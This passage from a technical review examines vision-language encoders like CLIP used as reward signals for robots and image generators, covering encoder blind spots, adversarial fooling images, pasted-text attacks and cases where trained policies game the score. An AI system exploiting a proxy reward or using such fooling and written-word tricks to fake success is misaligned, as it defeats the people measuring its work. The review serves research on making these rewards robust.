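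Attempted fixes helped less with position than with attributes. Kamath and colleagues tried giving more weight to captions with prepositions, fine-tuning on their own spatial data, and adding captions with the preposition switched. None of these improved results dramatically.

Encoders also count poorly. Even SigLIP got only 40.0% of the count pairs in MMVP-VLM right. A robot could earn nearly full reward for putting two plates on a table when the goal names three, or for leaving a box on a table when it belongs underneath. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, the policy learned to exploit an error closely related to the box example, since the requested drawer and the wrong one differ mainly in height. The plate example is a prediction from benchmark errors.

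### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one part, a model chooses among four descriptions of an image, some of which state that an object is absent. On one image collection, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right description was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. This gap suggests that CLIP gives "no dog" and "a dog" almost the same embedding.

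Increasing CLIP's size from 86 million to 632 million parameters didn't help it handle negation, and neither did switching to the newer encoders SigLIP or AIMv2. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) measured 23.9% accuracy for an unmodified SigLIP 2 model on multiple-choice questions about a different collection, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. In NegBench, fine-tuning CLIP on millions of synthetic captions containing negation raised its multiple-choice accuracy by 28 points.

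NegBench also tests retrieval, in which a model searches for images that fit a negated caption. These scores are less reliable. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the benchmark counts some images that fit the caption as errors because its labels list only one match.

Suppose a robot's goal is "a table with no cups on it". If the word "no" barely changes the text embedding, the score may be higher with cups in view than without them, which would reward the robot for leaving them there. This too is inference, because none of these benchmarks involved training a policy. A simple precaution is to write "an empty table" instead.

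### Present in the features, absent from the score

LeWorldModel's embeddings contained the agent's position even where the distance between embeddings no longer tracked it. CLIP's low benchmark scores could likewise come from how its embeddings are compared rather than from information they lack. Researchers test this by freezing the encoder and training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates.

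Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on scenes of two objects with different attributes. On three synthetic datasets, cosine similarity picked the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped 50% to 56% of the time. Probes trained on the image embeddings identified the attribute of a given object with 95% to 99% accuracy, on combinations they hadn't seen in training. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to recognize attributes without linking them to objects. Image probes on those encoders reached only 66%, so a probe can't recover this information from just any large embedding.

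Two images can have the same similarity to a sentence even when their embeddings record the difference between them. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, where the first encodes which shapes and colours are present and the second encodes which colour goes with which shape. A red cube with a blue sphere gets (0.98, 0.2), and a blue cube with a red sphere gets (0.98, −0.2). If the sentence "a red cube and a blue sphere" has the embedding (1, 0), both images score 0.98, but a probe that reads the sign of the second coordinate still separates them every time. Changing the sentence's embedding to (0.98, 0.2) would give the images scores of about 1.00 and 0.92, which is enough to steer an optimizer towards the right one.

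Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear transformation of CLIP's text embeddings on captions with swapped attributes, which improved CLIP's matching without changing the encoders.

Miranda and colleagues changed how the image and caption are compared. Their procedure cuts the image into many overlapping crops and the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", then finds the best-matching crop for each phrase and averages those similarities. This changed the percentage of test items that the largest SigLIP 2 model passed.

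| What the two scenes swap | One whole-image score | Phrases matched to crops |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 6.0 | 96.2 |
| Material | 2.4 | 91.7 |
| Size | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Quantity | 4.4 | 19.7 |

Both columns use the same encoder, so most of the colour and material errors came from reducing the comparison to one number. Results for size and quantity improved much less, probably because a crop around one object leaves out the surroundings needed to judge its size and count the others.

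Negation follows a similar pattern. According to *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), adding "not" to a concept shifts its text embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction, so the encoder registers the word. *Know-Thy-Not* raised SigLIP 2 from 23.9% to 81.0% by changing only the scoring method, without training. Its largest gain over ordinary similarity came from combining an adjusted caption embedding with a separate score for rejecting images that contain the unwanted object.

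An encoder can also represent spatial information in layers that the reward doesn't use. *Sophon* (2026) trained probes on each layer of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 to classify the direction of one object from another. Accuracy reached about 85% for all three encoders. In SigLIP and DINOv2, the information was concentrated in the middle layers, whereas a similarity reward normally uses the final output.

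These results make better scores possible, but a score built from a probe would still be a proxy that an optimizer could exploit.

### Encoders trained without captions

DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn from images alone, without captions, so they can retain textures, shapes and parts that a caption would leave out. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes DINOv2's training on about 142 million images, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output across different crops of the same picture.

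Tong and colleagues retrained a model that answers questions about images, using different mixes of CLIP and DINOv2 features. Raising the DINOv2 share to about 75% improved the model's answers about visual details, but adding DINOv2 also weakened its ability to follow instructions, which dropped sharply at 87.5%. DINOv2 was trained without text, so it has no built-in way to score a camera view against a sentence and mainly suits goals given as images.

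The advantage is clearest in the features of individual patches, the small squares these networks divide an image into. *RADIO1D* (2026) found that DINOv3's patch features vary smoothly and follow the outlines of objects, while SigLIP 2's are noisier. In SigLIP 2, the features of three patches at fixed positions summarize the whole image and contain little information about their own location.

Encoders trained without captions also miss some differences between images. Matching outputs across crops rewards the encoder for ignoring where in the frame an object appears, which would make the whole-image embedding a poor guide to exact position. Long training can also erode local detail. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) explains that patch features grow more similar to the whole-image summary as training continues. DINOv3 counters this with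 Gram anchoring, an extra objective that preserves the pattern of similarities between patches.

An encoder that captures more spatial detail may not keep that detail in its whole-image vector. *SpaRRTa* (2026) compared DINOv2 with VGGT, a model trained on 3D geometry, on recognizing spatial relations. DINOv2 did better when the probe could use only the whole-image vector, but VGGT did better when the probe could use all the patches, because VGGT spreads its spatial detail across them.

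When the goal is an image, a scene that looks right overall can score as a match even though the object is slightly out of place. Comparing the two images patch by patch keeps more detail about the object's position, but every patch of the robot's arm and the background also counts toward the score, so a small object can still have little effect on it.

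## When the optimizer can change the image itself

A robot can change its camera view only by moving itself or the things around it. An optimizer that sets pixels directly, or trains a network to produce them, isn't limited by a body or physics, so it can exploit encoder errors that no arrangement of real objects would trigger.

### Following the gradient in pixel space

A program can calculate how much a similarity score would change if any one pixel value rose slightly. The list of these effects for all pixel values is the gradient. To search for a high-scoring image, the program starts from a random image x and repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient:

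x ← x + η ∇ₓ cos(f(x), g(t))

Here f is the image encoder, g the text encoder, t the sentence and η the step size. CLIP's input has 150,528 pixel values, so tiny effects add up. Suppose shifting one value by one brightness level out of 256, in the right direction, adds 0.000002 to the score. Shifting every value this way would add about 0.3, roughly the score CLIP gives a photograph with a fitting caption. The procedure does not require the pixels to form a shape.

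*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes a search that changed the image itself, starting from a noisy grey one. With ordinary CLIP, the search produced mostly noise.

The result depends on the search procedure, though. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) obtained images that fit the meaning of their prompts, but even a harmless prompt about a beautiful landscape could produce sexually explicit images.

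### One image for many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that CLIP would match with many unrelated captions. Their first target was a set of ten captions, each giving the title and painter of a famous artwork. With s(x, c) as the cosine similarity of image x and caption c, the search minimized

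L(x) = −min s(x, c), taken over all ten captions

The minimum makes the search work on whichever caption currently scores worst, so it can't succeed by matching a few captions very well.

The search took three forms. The first changed pixels freely for 1,000 gradient steps. The second started from an existing picture and could change each pixel value by at most 15 brightness levels. The third used only the scores CLIP returned, without gradients, to adjust the inputs of an image decoder, a network that turns a shorter list of numbers into a picture.

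| Image | Similarity to the ten captions |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Each real painting, with its own caption | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Search through a decoder's inputs | 0.32 to 0.38 |
| Existing picture with limited pixel changes | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Free pixel search | 0.54 to 0.55 |

The image from the free search shows nothing a person would recognize, yet CLIP ranks it above the Mona Lisa as a match for "Mona Lisa". In a second experiment, the researchers optimized one image for 25 ImageNet categories, and it scored higher than 99.92% of the real photographs in those categories. It also scored higher than 87.3% of the real photographs, on average, in the 975 categories they hadn't targeted.

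Freiberger and colleagues link this weakness to the modality gap. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, which is why even a good match scores only about 0.3. The captions lie close together, so one point can be near many of them. Suppose n caption embeddings have length 1 and every pair has similarity ρ. An image embedding that points along their average then has this similarity to each:

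√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

For ten captions with a pairwise similarity of 0.5, this gives 0.74. Ordinary photographs don't produce embeddings that point that way, but a search over pixels can also try other images.

To test the explanation, the researchers moved the image and text embeddings a quarter of the way towards each other. The image that had beaten 99.92% of the real photographs then beat only 3.2%. The change was much less effective against an optimizer that could adapt to it. A new search against the modified model found an image that beat 63.2% of the photographs.

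They also trained a detector that distinguished fooling images from ordinary ones with 99.01% accuracy. The fooling images came from a search that wasn't designed to evade the detector, so the figure doesn't show how well the detector would work as part of a reward.

Several models have this weakness. Fooling images also outscored real photographs on SigLIP and BLIP, two later image-text models. On a CLIP model with an older type of image encoder, they scored about as well as real photographs.

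### Random crops and image priors

Early programs that generated pictures with CLIP, such as VQGAN+CLIP in 2021, had to avoid these patterns, typically by scoring many random crops of the image and searching over the inputs of an image generator instead of raw pixels.

With n random crops T₁ to Tₙ, each resized to fit the encoder, the search maximizes the average score:

(1/n) × Σ cos(f(Tᵢ(x)), g(t))

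A picture of a dog usually still shows a dog after a moderate crop, but a fooling pattern is more fragile. Freiberger and colleagues found that the information in their fooling images was spread across the whole picture, so cropping or covering part of it weakened the effect. Averaging the similarity score over crops therefore favours content that a person can recognize, though the search could still find a pattern that survives cropping.

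The generator acts as an image prior, which makes some images much easier to reach than others. Freiberger's decoder search adjusted 7,056 numbers, whereas the same picture has 338,688 pixel values, and it scored much lower than the free pixel search. Part of that difference may come from the decoder search not using a gradient. It took 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, or more than half a million images.

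Even so, its image scored at least as well as the real paintings. An image prior can therefore reduce the problem without removing it, and an optimizer can find false positives without the gradient. Reinforcement learners and cross-entropy planners also work from scores alone.

### Written words that override the picture

CLIP learned from captioned web images, many of which contain writing. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found many individual units inside CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to pictures of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

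Researchers pasted a short text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often a classifier built on CLIP's features switched to their target category.

| Pasted text | Intended category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

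In another example, the word "pizza" on a photograph of a Chihuahua made the classifier give pizza a probability of 83.7%. The researchers had searched for texts that worked well, so these rates don't describe an average word. But the method needs little skill, and OpenAI reported that photographs of handwritten text often fooled the model too.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested handwriting more widely, using 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. They compared each image's similarity to the object's name with its similarity to the written word. With one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models (ViT-L-14), the object's name scored higher for 99.14% of the images when the words were covered up, but for only 40.14% when they were visible.

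Across 99 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. A SigLIP model fell by about 18 points, to 81.4%. One design scored between 68.4% and 91.8%, depending on which of ten datasets it was trained on. GPT-4o, a large model that answers questions about images, fell only from 99.48% to 96.82%.

These errors could affect a similarity reward. If the goal is "a mug on the shelf", a note with those words might raise the score while the shelf stays empty. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies this weakness in household robots, using printed stickers. In all of these experiments a person chose and placed the word, so they show that the error exists, but not that an optimizer would discover it. An optimizer that controls pixels could draw the letters itself.

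Several defences target written words in the image. Earlier ones fine-tuned the model or learned a correction to its embeddings, and *Dyslexify* (2025) proposes one that needs no gradient-based training.

### Image generators trained on a score

A text-to-image generator makes a picture by removing noise in steps. Developers often fine-tune these generators with reinforcement learning, using a learned score as the reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides these scores into those that measure beauty or human preference and those that measure how well the picture fits the prompt. Many are built on encoders like CLIP. Each score covers only part of what people want from a picture, so the generator can exploit what the score misses. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes this failure as the score rising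 while people judge the pictures to be worse.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator on HPSv2, a score meant to predict which pictures people prefer. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed.

The paper puts this down partly to how the training method, GRPO, uses the scores. GRPO generates a group of pictures for the same prompt and converts each score r into an advantage, which measures how far the picture is above or below the group's average:

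advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their normalized advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If they score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 instead, the advantages are the same. Once all the pictures in a group are about equally good, the remaining differences in score may be mostly quirks of the scoring model, but training still reinforces them as strongly as it would large differences.

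*Pref-GRPO* instead compares the pictures in a group two at a time and rewards each one according to how often it wins. Training was much more stable, and the pictures didn't degrade during long runs. But the comparisons still come from a learned model, so the optimizer can still exploit any consistent bias in them.

*Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that another part of the training procedure, giving every noise-removal step the same reward, encourages shortcuts such as repeated structures, exaggerated local patterns and near-identical pictures. Methods often use the same reward throughout, although early and late steps have different roles. The paper's remedy is to adapt the optimization to the stage of generation.

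### A video that copies the goal picture

An optimizer that produces video could match a goal picture simply by showing it. *EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut on the reward for its video generator. The generator takes a first-person picture and an instruction, such as putting a can back, and produces a video of someone carrying out the task. In the last training stage, it makes six videos for each task. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, scores them, and training moves the generator towards the higher-scoring ones.

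One part of the reward measures how well the end of the video matches a picture of the goal. The researchers made a static video that repeated the goal picture throughout, and it scored 0.82 out of 1 on this part. Its last frame would have been a perfect match under an embedding-distance cost.

The static video scored only 0.44 on the full reward, compared with a median of 0.68 for generated videos. It scored 0.21 on temporal causality, which measures whether events have visible causes and follow plausible physics. It scored 0.30 on consistency with the starting scene, because that part of the reward penalizes surroundings that appear only in the goal picture. Training compares each video with the other five for the same task, so a static copy would usually count as a bad example.

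This was a single trick that the researchers built by hand, so a long search might still find others. Some evidence suggests that exploitation wasn't widespread. In a blind study, people rated how well the videos fit their instructions at 4.75 out of 5 after the last training stage, up from 3.94 before it. Several measures that weren't part of the reward also improved.

Scoring whole videos seems to have been important. A frame can look right on its own even when the events leading up to it are impossible. When Shen and colleagues applied an image-based training objective to each frame separately, the videos were less realistic than with no reward training, with a measured distance from real video of 231.60 instead of 218.72.

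### What the optimizer controls

CLIP gives Freiberger's pixel pattern a very high score, but that error is harmless in a robot arm's reward because the arm couldn't create the pattern by pushing blocks. The arm that placed its hand in front of a ball in 2017 exploited an error it could produce by moving. Rocamonde and colleagues chose the simulator's textures in their humanoid experiments, so the policy could exploit only false positives that came from body poses.

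Freiberger's experiments kept the encoder the same and varied how much the search could change each pixel. Scores fell when the changes had to be small, and the search gave poor results with a limit of 10 brightness levels or fewer.

*Pixels still beat text* compares adding text stickers to an image with changing its pixels. CLIP originally misclassified 12.63% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Adding a sticker with the name of the correct category removed all of these errors. Yet a small change to the pixels could still make CLIP confidently classify a frog labelled "frog" as an automobile. An optimizer that controls every pixel can therefore overcome a label that would be decisive if it could only place stickers.

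A robot with access to a pen, a printed label or a screen could exploit the errors that written words cause in image embeddings. A planner that scores a world model's predictions may also reach embeddings that no real scene would produce.

### Adversarially trained encoders

Adversarial training tries to remove the fragile patterns from the encoder itself. For each training image, a program looks for the small pixel change that shifts the embedding the most. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the embedding stays close to where it was. One common version minimizes

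max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², over all changes δ no larger than ε

Here f₀ is the original encoder, f the one in training, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* repeated its pixel search with adversarially trained encoders. The search had produced noise with ordinary CLIP, but with these encoders it produced images with clearly recognizable features described in the sentence. The images were less realistic than those found when the target was another image's embedding, and the paper suggests that the modality gap is the reason. Adversarial training therefore seems to help more with goal images than with sentences.

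Training an encoder to ignore fragile patterns usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, because it also learns to ignore some useful fine detail. This could create new blind spots for a robot, for example if only a few faint pixels distinguish a closed gripper from a nearly closed one.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against small changes like those used in training. A sticky note with a word on it, or a hand held in front of a ball, changes part of the image by far more than ε. A robust encoder can therefore make pixel search much less effective and still give a high score to a false positive that a robot can physically create.

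## Robot poses trained from a text prompt

With their simulated humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues tested whether the poses that score highest with CLIP are the ones the sentence describes.

### Eight poses from eight sentences

The researchers took a standard humanoid from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and wrote one sentence for each of eight tasks. They kept the first wording they tried, such as "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg". CLIP similarity to that sentence was the only reward. Each run lasted 10 million steps, split into episodes of 100.

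MuJoCo has no built-in reward for poses like kneeling, so a person had to judge the results. For each task, the researchers trained the robot with four random seeds and kept the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One of them then watched 100 episodes and sorted them by how long the robot held the pose (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps). An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

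| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Side splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

Choosing the policy by its CLIP reward makes the five perfect scores more convincing. If one of the four runs had found a wrong pose that earned a higher CLIP reward than the right one, the researchers would have evaluated that run and seen it fail. But we can't tell from this procedure how many of the four runs succeeded. The only rater also worked on the project and may have been generous with borderline poses. The researchers acknowledged that their protocol was basic and might be biased, and they published videos so that readers could judge the poses.

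### Which failures count as exploitation

Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg is very hard or even impossible in this simulator because the humanoid's feet are round. If it is impossible, no reward could have taught the pose, and the failure isn't evidence against CLIP. Training the same robot on a hand-written reward for balancing on one leg would test this.

They explain the two arm poses differently. A humanoid with crossed arms or hands on its hips looks much like one that is just standing, and they conjecture that CLIP can't detect such small differences. If so, ordinary standing would earn almost the full reward, and the policy may be exploiting this.

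Another explanation is that crossed arms do score higher, but the learner failed to hold them. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a post about the same experiments, reports that the robot could briefly cross its arms or stand on one leg but couldn't do either competently. To tell the explanations apart, one could put the humanoid in the correct pose by hand and compare its CLIP score with that of the pose the policy settled into. If the policy's pose scores at least as high, it is a false positive. The published success rates for these tasks don't answer this because they come only from human labels.

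### Textures and camera

The simulator's appearance affected the reward as much as the task's wording did. The researchers first saw this in MountainCar, a simple control problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. With the plain original graphics, CLIP's reward peaked in roughly the right place, but it was so uneven along the way that the agent had nothing to exploit and never learned the task. After the researchers added realistic textures and the baseline-prompt correction described below, most settings reached 100% success.

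In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart. The standard version ends the episode when the pole falls, so any positive reward, even a constant one, teaches the agent to keep the pole up. They removed this rule to avoid a misleading success, and CLIP's reward still taught the agent to balance.

The researchers made the colours of the humanoid robot and its background more realistic. They also replaced a camera that followed the robot with a fixed one looking slightly downward. Success at kneeling depended on both changes.

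| Camera | Textures | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Original | Modified | 91% |
| Modified | Modified | 100% |

The researchers attribute this to realistic images being closer to CLIP's training data. The table has no row for the new camera with the old textures, so it doesn't isolate the camera's effect. It does show that a prompt and encoder that work in one simulator can fail in another that merely looks different.

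### Larger encoders

Rocamonde and colleagues tried to train a robot to kneel using rewards from four CLIP models. The robot succeeded 100% of the time with the largest model, ViT-bigG-14, and 0% with the other three, including the next largest, ViT-H-14. Yet a measure of the reward's error fell smoothly as model size increased.

That measure is the EPIC distance. A person labelled a set of images 1 if the robot was kneeling and 0 if it wasn't. With ρ as the correlation between these labels and the CLIP rewards, the distance is

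D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 if the reward separates the two groups perfectly, about 0.71 if the reward is unrelated to the labels, and 1 if it ranks them in reverse.

A smooth fall in error can produce a sudden jump in success because an optimizer picks whichever pose scores highest. Suppose the goal is to kneel, and kneeling scores 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26 with four models of increasing size, while crouching scores 0.25 with all of them. A good optimizer will crouch with the first three models and kneel only with the fourth, even though the reward for kneeling rises steadily. This is one possible cause of the jump, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

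The labelled images also came from policies trained with the largest model, so they may not include poses that a smaller model scores wrongly and that a policy trained with that model would reach.

Lindner and colleagues saw behaviour that looked like reward hacking in preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models, and it disappeared entirely with bigger ones. They called robustness to optimization pressure the first major open question about the method. Rocamonde and colleagues also left that question for future work, and recommended independent monitoring of agents trained this way. A larger encoder may have removed the false positives, or it may have made them so rare that the agent didn't find one in 10 million training steps.

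### Subtracting a baseline prompt

To reduce the influence of image features that have nothing to do with the task, Rocamonde and colleagues added a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For kneeling, the goal prompt is "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline prompt is "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal prompt, the baseline prompt and the current image, each scaled to length 1. The reward is

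R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖²

Here proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g, and α sets the strength of the correction. The formula reduces to ordinary cosine similarity when α = 0. Setting α = 1 removes every part of s perpendicular to the direction from b to g, which represents the change from "a robot" to "a kneeling robot".

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, which represent the robot, kneeling and a shadow on the floor. The baseline prompt's embedding is (1, 0, 0) and the goal prompt's is (0.8, 0.6, 0). An image of a standing robot without a shadow has the embedding (1, 0, 0), and an image of a kneeling robot with a strong shadow has the embedding (0.64, 0.48, 0.6).

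| Image | Reward with α = 0 | Reward with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, no shadow | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kneeling, strong shadow | 0.80 | 0.998 |

Ordinary similarity gives the two images the same reward because the shadow lowers the kneeling robot's reward as much as kneeling raises it. The projection discards the shadow, so the two images get different rewards.

The correction can't help when the encoder barely registers the difference, for example if crossing the arms hardly moves the image embedding along the line. Consistent with this, the researchers saw no improvement on the three failed humanoid tasks at strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the larger values made performance worse. Full projection also risks removing relevant information, because the difference between two sentences may not capture the whole task. For kneeling, intermediate strengths lowered the EPIC distance, and they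 helped small models more than large ones.

### A runner that holds one pose

A reward computed from single images can also fail on tasks that consist of movement, because it does not depend on how the pose changes from one image to the next. Photos of runners usually show them in mid-stride, so a mid-stride pose may match "a humanoid robot running" better than the other phases of a stride do. If that pose scores 0.30 and a full running cycle averages 0.27, then over 100 steps holding the pose earns 30 and running earns 27. The robot can therefore earn more by holding still in mid-stride than by running, even when the encoder scores every image correctly.

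*MVR* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this problem and proposes scoring videos instead. Its method, Multi-View Video Reward Shaping, adds a visual reward to an ordinary task reward, such as one for keeping a set forward speed.

1. The program renders one episode in nine as a video, from a randomly chosen camera out of four placed around the robot. A video encoder scores 64-frame clips against the task sentence.
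2. A small network learns to assign a relevance f(s) to each state of the robot, in much the same way as Christiano and colleagues' network learned rewards from human choices between clips. Here the difference between two clips' video scores takes the place of the human choice. A second training objective reduces the influence of the camera angle.
3. The program stores the ten best-scoring state sequences so far as a reference set. The reward for a state compares its relevance with that of states s′ from this set:

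r(s) = r_task(s) + w × average of log σ(f(s) − f(s′))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and w is a weight chosen for each task. The logarithm is about −1.31 if f(s) is 1 below the reference level, −0.69 at that level, and −0.31 if f(s) is 1 above it. The visual reward therefore has the strongest influence when the robot is far from its best attempts. Luo, Zhang and colleagues describe the term as vanishing when the robot matches the reference set, although the formula gives −0.69 there. In their measurements on a sitting task, the term's average size near the end of successful episodes fell to about 23% of its early value.

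The experiments used HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks with a maximum return of 1,000, with three seeds per task. The baselines were the same learning algorithm trained on the task reward alone, and on the task reward plus single-image CLIP similarity.

| Task | Task reward only | With image similarity | With MVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 | 535 | 927 |
| Run | 648 | 15 | 749 |
| Slopes | 515 | 163 | 735 |
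| Stairs | 283 | 45 | 209 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 919 |
| Balance on a board | 257 | 654 | 300 |

Image similarity helped with standing and balancing, where one pose is the goal, but ruined running even though the task still rewarded speed. This fits the static-pose account, but the comparison used ViT-H-14, and agents trained with that image model had also failed to learn kneeling in the earlier study. Some of the drop in running performance may therefore come from a weak encoder. In an ablation, MVR also did worse with images than with video, which supports the case for video.

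Using several cameras helped when one view hid part of the body. On a course through a dense field of thin poles, MVR scored 956, compared with 602 for the task reward alone. But a single well-chosen camera can beat a random mix of cameras. For running, the best fixed camera scored 875, compared with 749 for the mix.

The visual reward also corrected false positives in the hand-written reward. In a task where a robot must sit on a movable chair, the hand-written reward was high whenever the robot was close to the chair, even if it was only leaning on the chair or perched on one of the chair's legs. MVR lowered the reward for these positions. The raw video score had a correlation of 0.91 with success across 100 recorded attempts.

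But when the researchers trained on the visual reward alone, returns stayed below 10 on all four tasks, including 2.6 on this one. So a high correlation on recorded attempts doesn't mean that a score can train a policy by itself. The method still rates the relevance of each state separately, so a robot might collect visual reward by staying in one highly rated state. The task reward for moving forward discourages this.

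### Rewarding success once

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, a study from Google DeepMind, turned CLIP's score into a yes-or-no judgement. Their method compares the current view with the goal sentence and with sentences for other goals in the same environment. The probability of goal l given view o is

p = exp(cos(o, l) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(o, l′) / τ)

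The sum runs over the goal and the alternatives, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences count. If p exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. The agent can't gain by staying in a pose that partly resembles the goal, as the humanoid could with its step-by-step reward.

If the goal scores 0.30, three alternatives score 0.26 each, and τ is 0.01, the goal's probability is about 0.95. Raising all four scores by the same amount leaves that probability unchanged, so an image pattern that matches every sentence equally doesn't help. But the method can rule out a mistake only if one of the alternatives describes it. If the goal is to lift a ball and no alternative mentions a hand in front of a ball, the hovering hand may still get a high probability.

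The researchers trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on an emulated Android device. They used the true reward only for evaluation. It rose with the CLIP reward, though a systematic gap remained. Within the training budget, they never saw the true reward drop while the CLIP reward kept rising. The gap means the CLIP reward wasn't fully accurate, and longer training could still have made it less accurate.

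Increasing the encoder from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved both its detection of success on recorded episodes and the trained agents' true performance. Prompts that described the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than commands beginning with "Open".

### A gripper where the handle should have taken it

Robot arms provide a clearer example of exploitation than the humanoid's crossed arms. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated arm with a similarity reward from LIV, a vision-language encoder designed for robots. In a door-opening task, the gripper moved to where it would have been after opening the door, without touching the handle. In a window-closing task, it moved close to the window and again did not touch the handle. The arm had learned to reproduce only the easy part of the final scene, like the planner that moves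 the hand but not the block.

Fu and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to the difference between the encoder's training data and the simulator. They tested several rewards on ten tasks from Meta-World, a simulated robot-arm benchmark, with five seeds each. The task reward was 1 on success and 0 otherwise.

| Reward and training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Similarity reward only | 0% |
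| Task reward only | 37% |
| Task reward plus LIV similarity | 28% |
| The same, with a second agent to help explore | 54% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Adding the baseline-prompt projection to the similarity-only reward also gave 0% success. Adding LIV similarity to the task reward cut success at opening the door from 50% to 0%, so the extra guidance steered the arm away from successes it would otherwise have found. For reaching a target position, however, adding LIV similarity raised success from 60% to 80%.

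FuRL keeps the encoder fixed and trains two small networks that adjust its image and text embeddings. Their main training objective compares an image o⁺ from a successful episode with an image o⁻ from a failed one:

loss = max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + δ)

The loss is zero only when the successful image scores higher than the failed one by at least the margin δ. If the failed image scores 0.30, the successful one 0.28 and δ is 0.05, the loss is 0.07, and training raises the successful image's score relative to the failed one's. A similar objective ranks later images in a successful episode above earlier ones.

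This fix needs successful episodes, and a robot stuck beside an untouched handle won't produce any. FuRL therefore switches control within each episode between the agent that receives the similarity reward and a second agent that learns only from the task reward. Without the second agent, training failed completely on the door and button-pressing tasks. None of the methods solved the peg-insertion or pick-and-place tasks.

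FuRL also raised average success from 38% to 70% with plain CLIP as the encoder. But it depends on a reliable signal of true success, which is what a text prompt was meant to replace. When Luo, Zhang and colleagues tried it on their humanoid tasks, it did much worse than MVR, probably because successful episodes were too rare to learn from.

### Rewards that barely register distance in Minecraft

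Minecraft agents have a different problem, a reward that may change too little as they approach their target. *MineDojo* (2022) introduced MineCLIP, a CLIP-like model for Minecraft videos that scores the agent's last 16 frames against a text goal. The paper reports that this score works as a dense reward without further training, but later researchers measured how poorly it tracks distance to the target.

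*Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) compares each model's reward with a cow's apparent size on screen over 5,000 steps of an agent hunting it, using a scale that emphasizes small sizes. The correlation was 0.62 for the official MineCLIP, 0.66 for the paper's own version of MineCLIP and 0.81 for its new model, CLIP4MC. A distant cow takes up little of the image, so a reward that barely responds to its size gives the agent little incentive to walk towards it.

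*Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares MineCLIP with a "focal" reward designed to track distance to the target. The focal reward correlated more strongly with the true distance and was the only one with which the agent mastered all four skills tested. Most of this suggests a missing signal rather than a false positive, since the agent needs guidance before it can reach a misleading state.

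*RL-GPT* (2024) keeps the MineCLIP score and adds a hand-written reward for distance. In combat tasks, the agent earns the amount by which it has beaten its previous closest approach:

r_distance = max(smallest earlier distance − current distance, 0)

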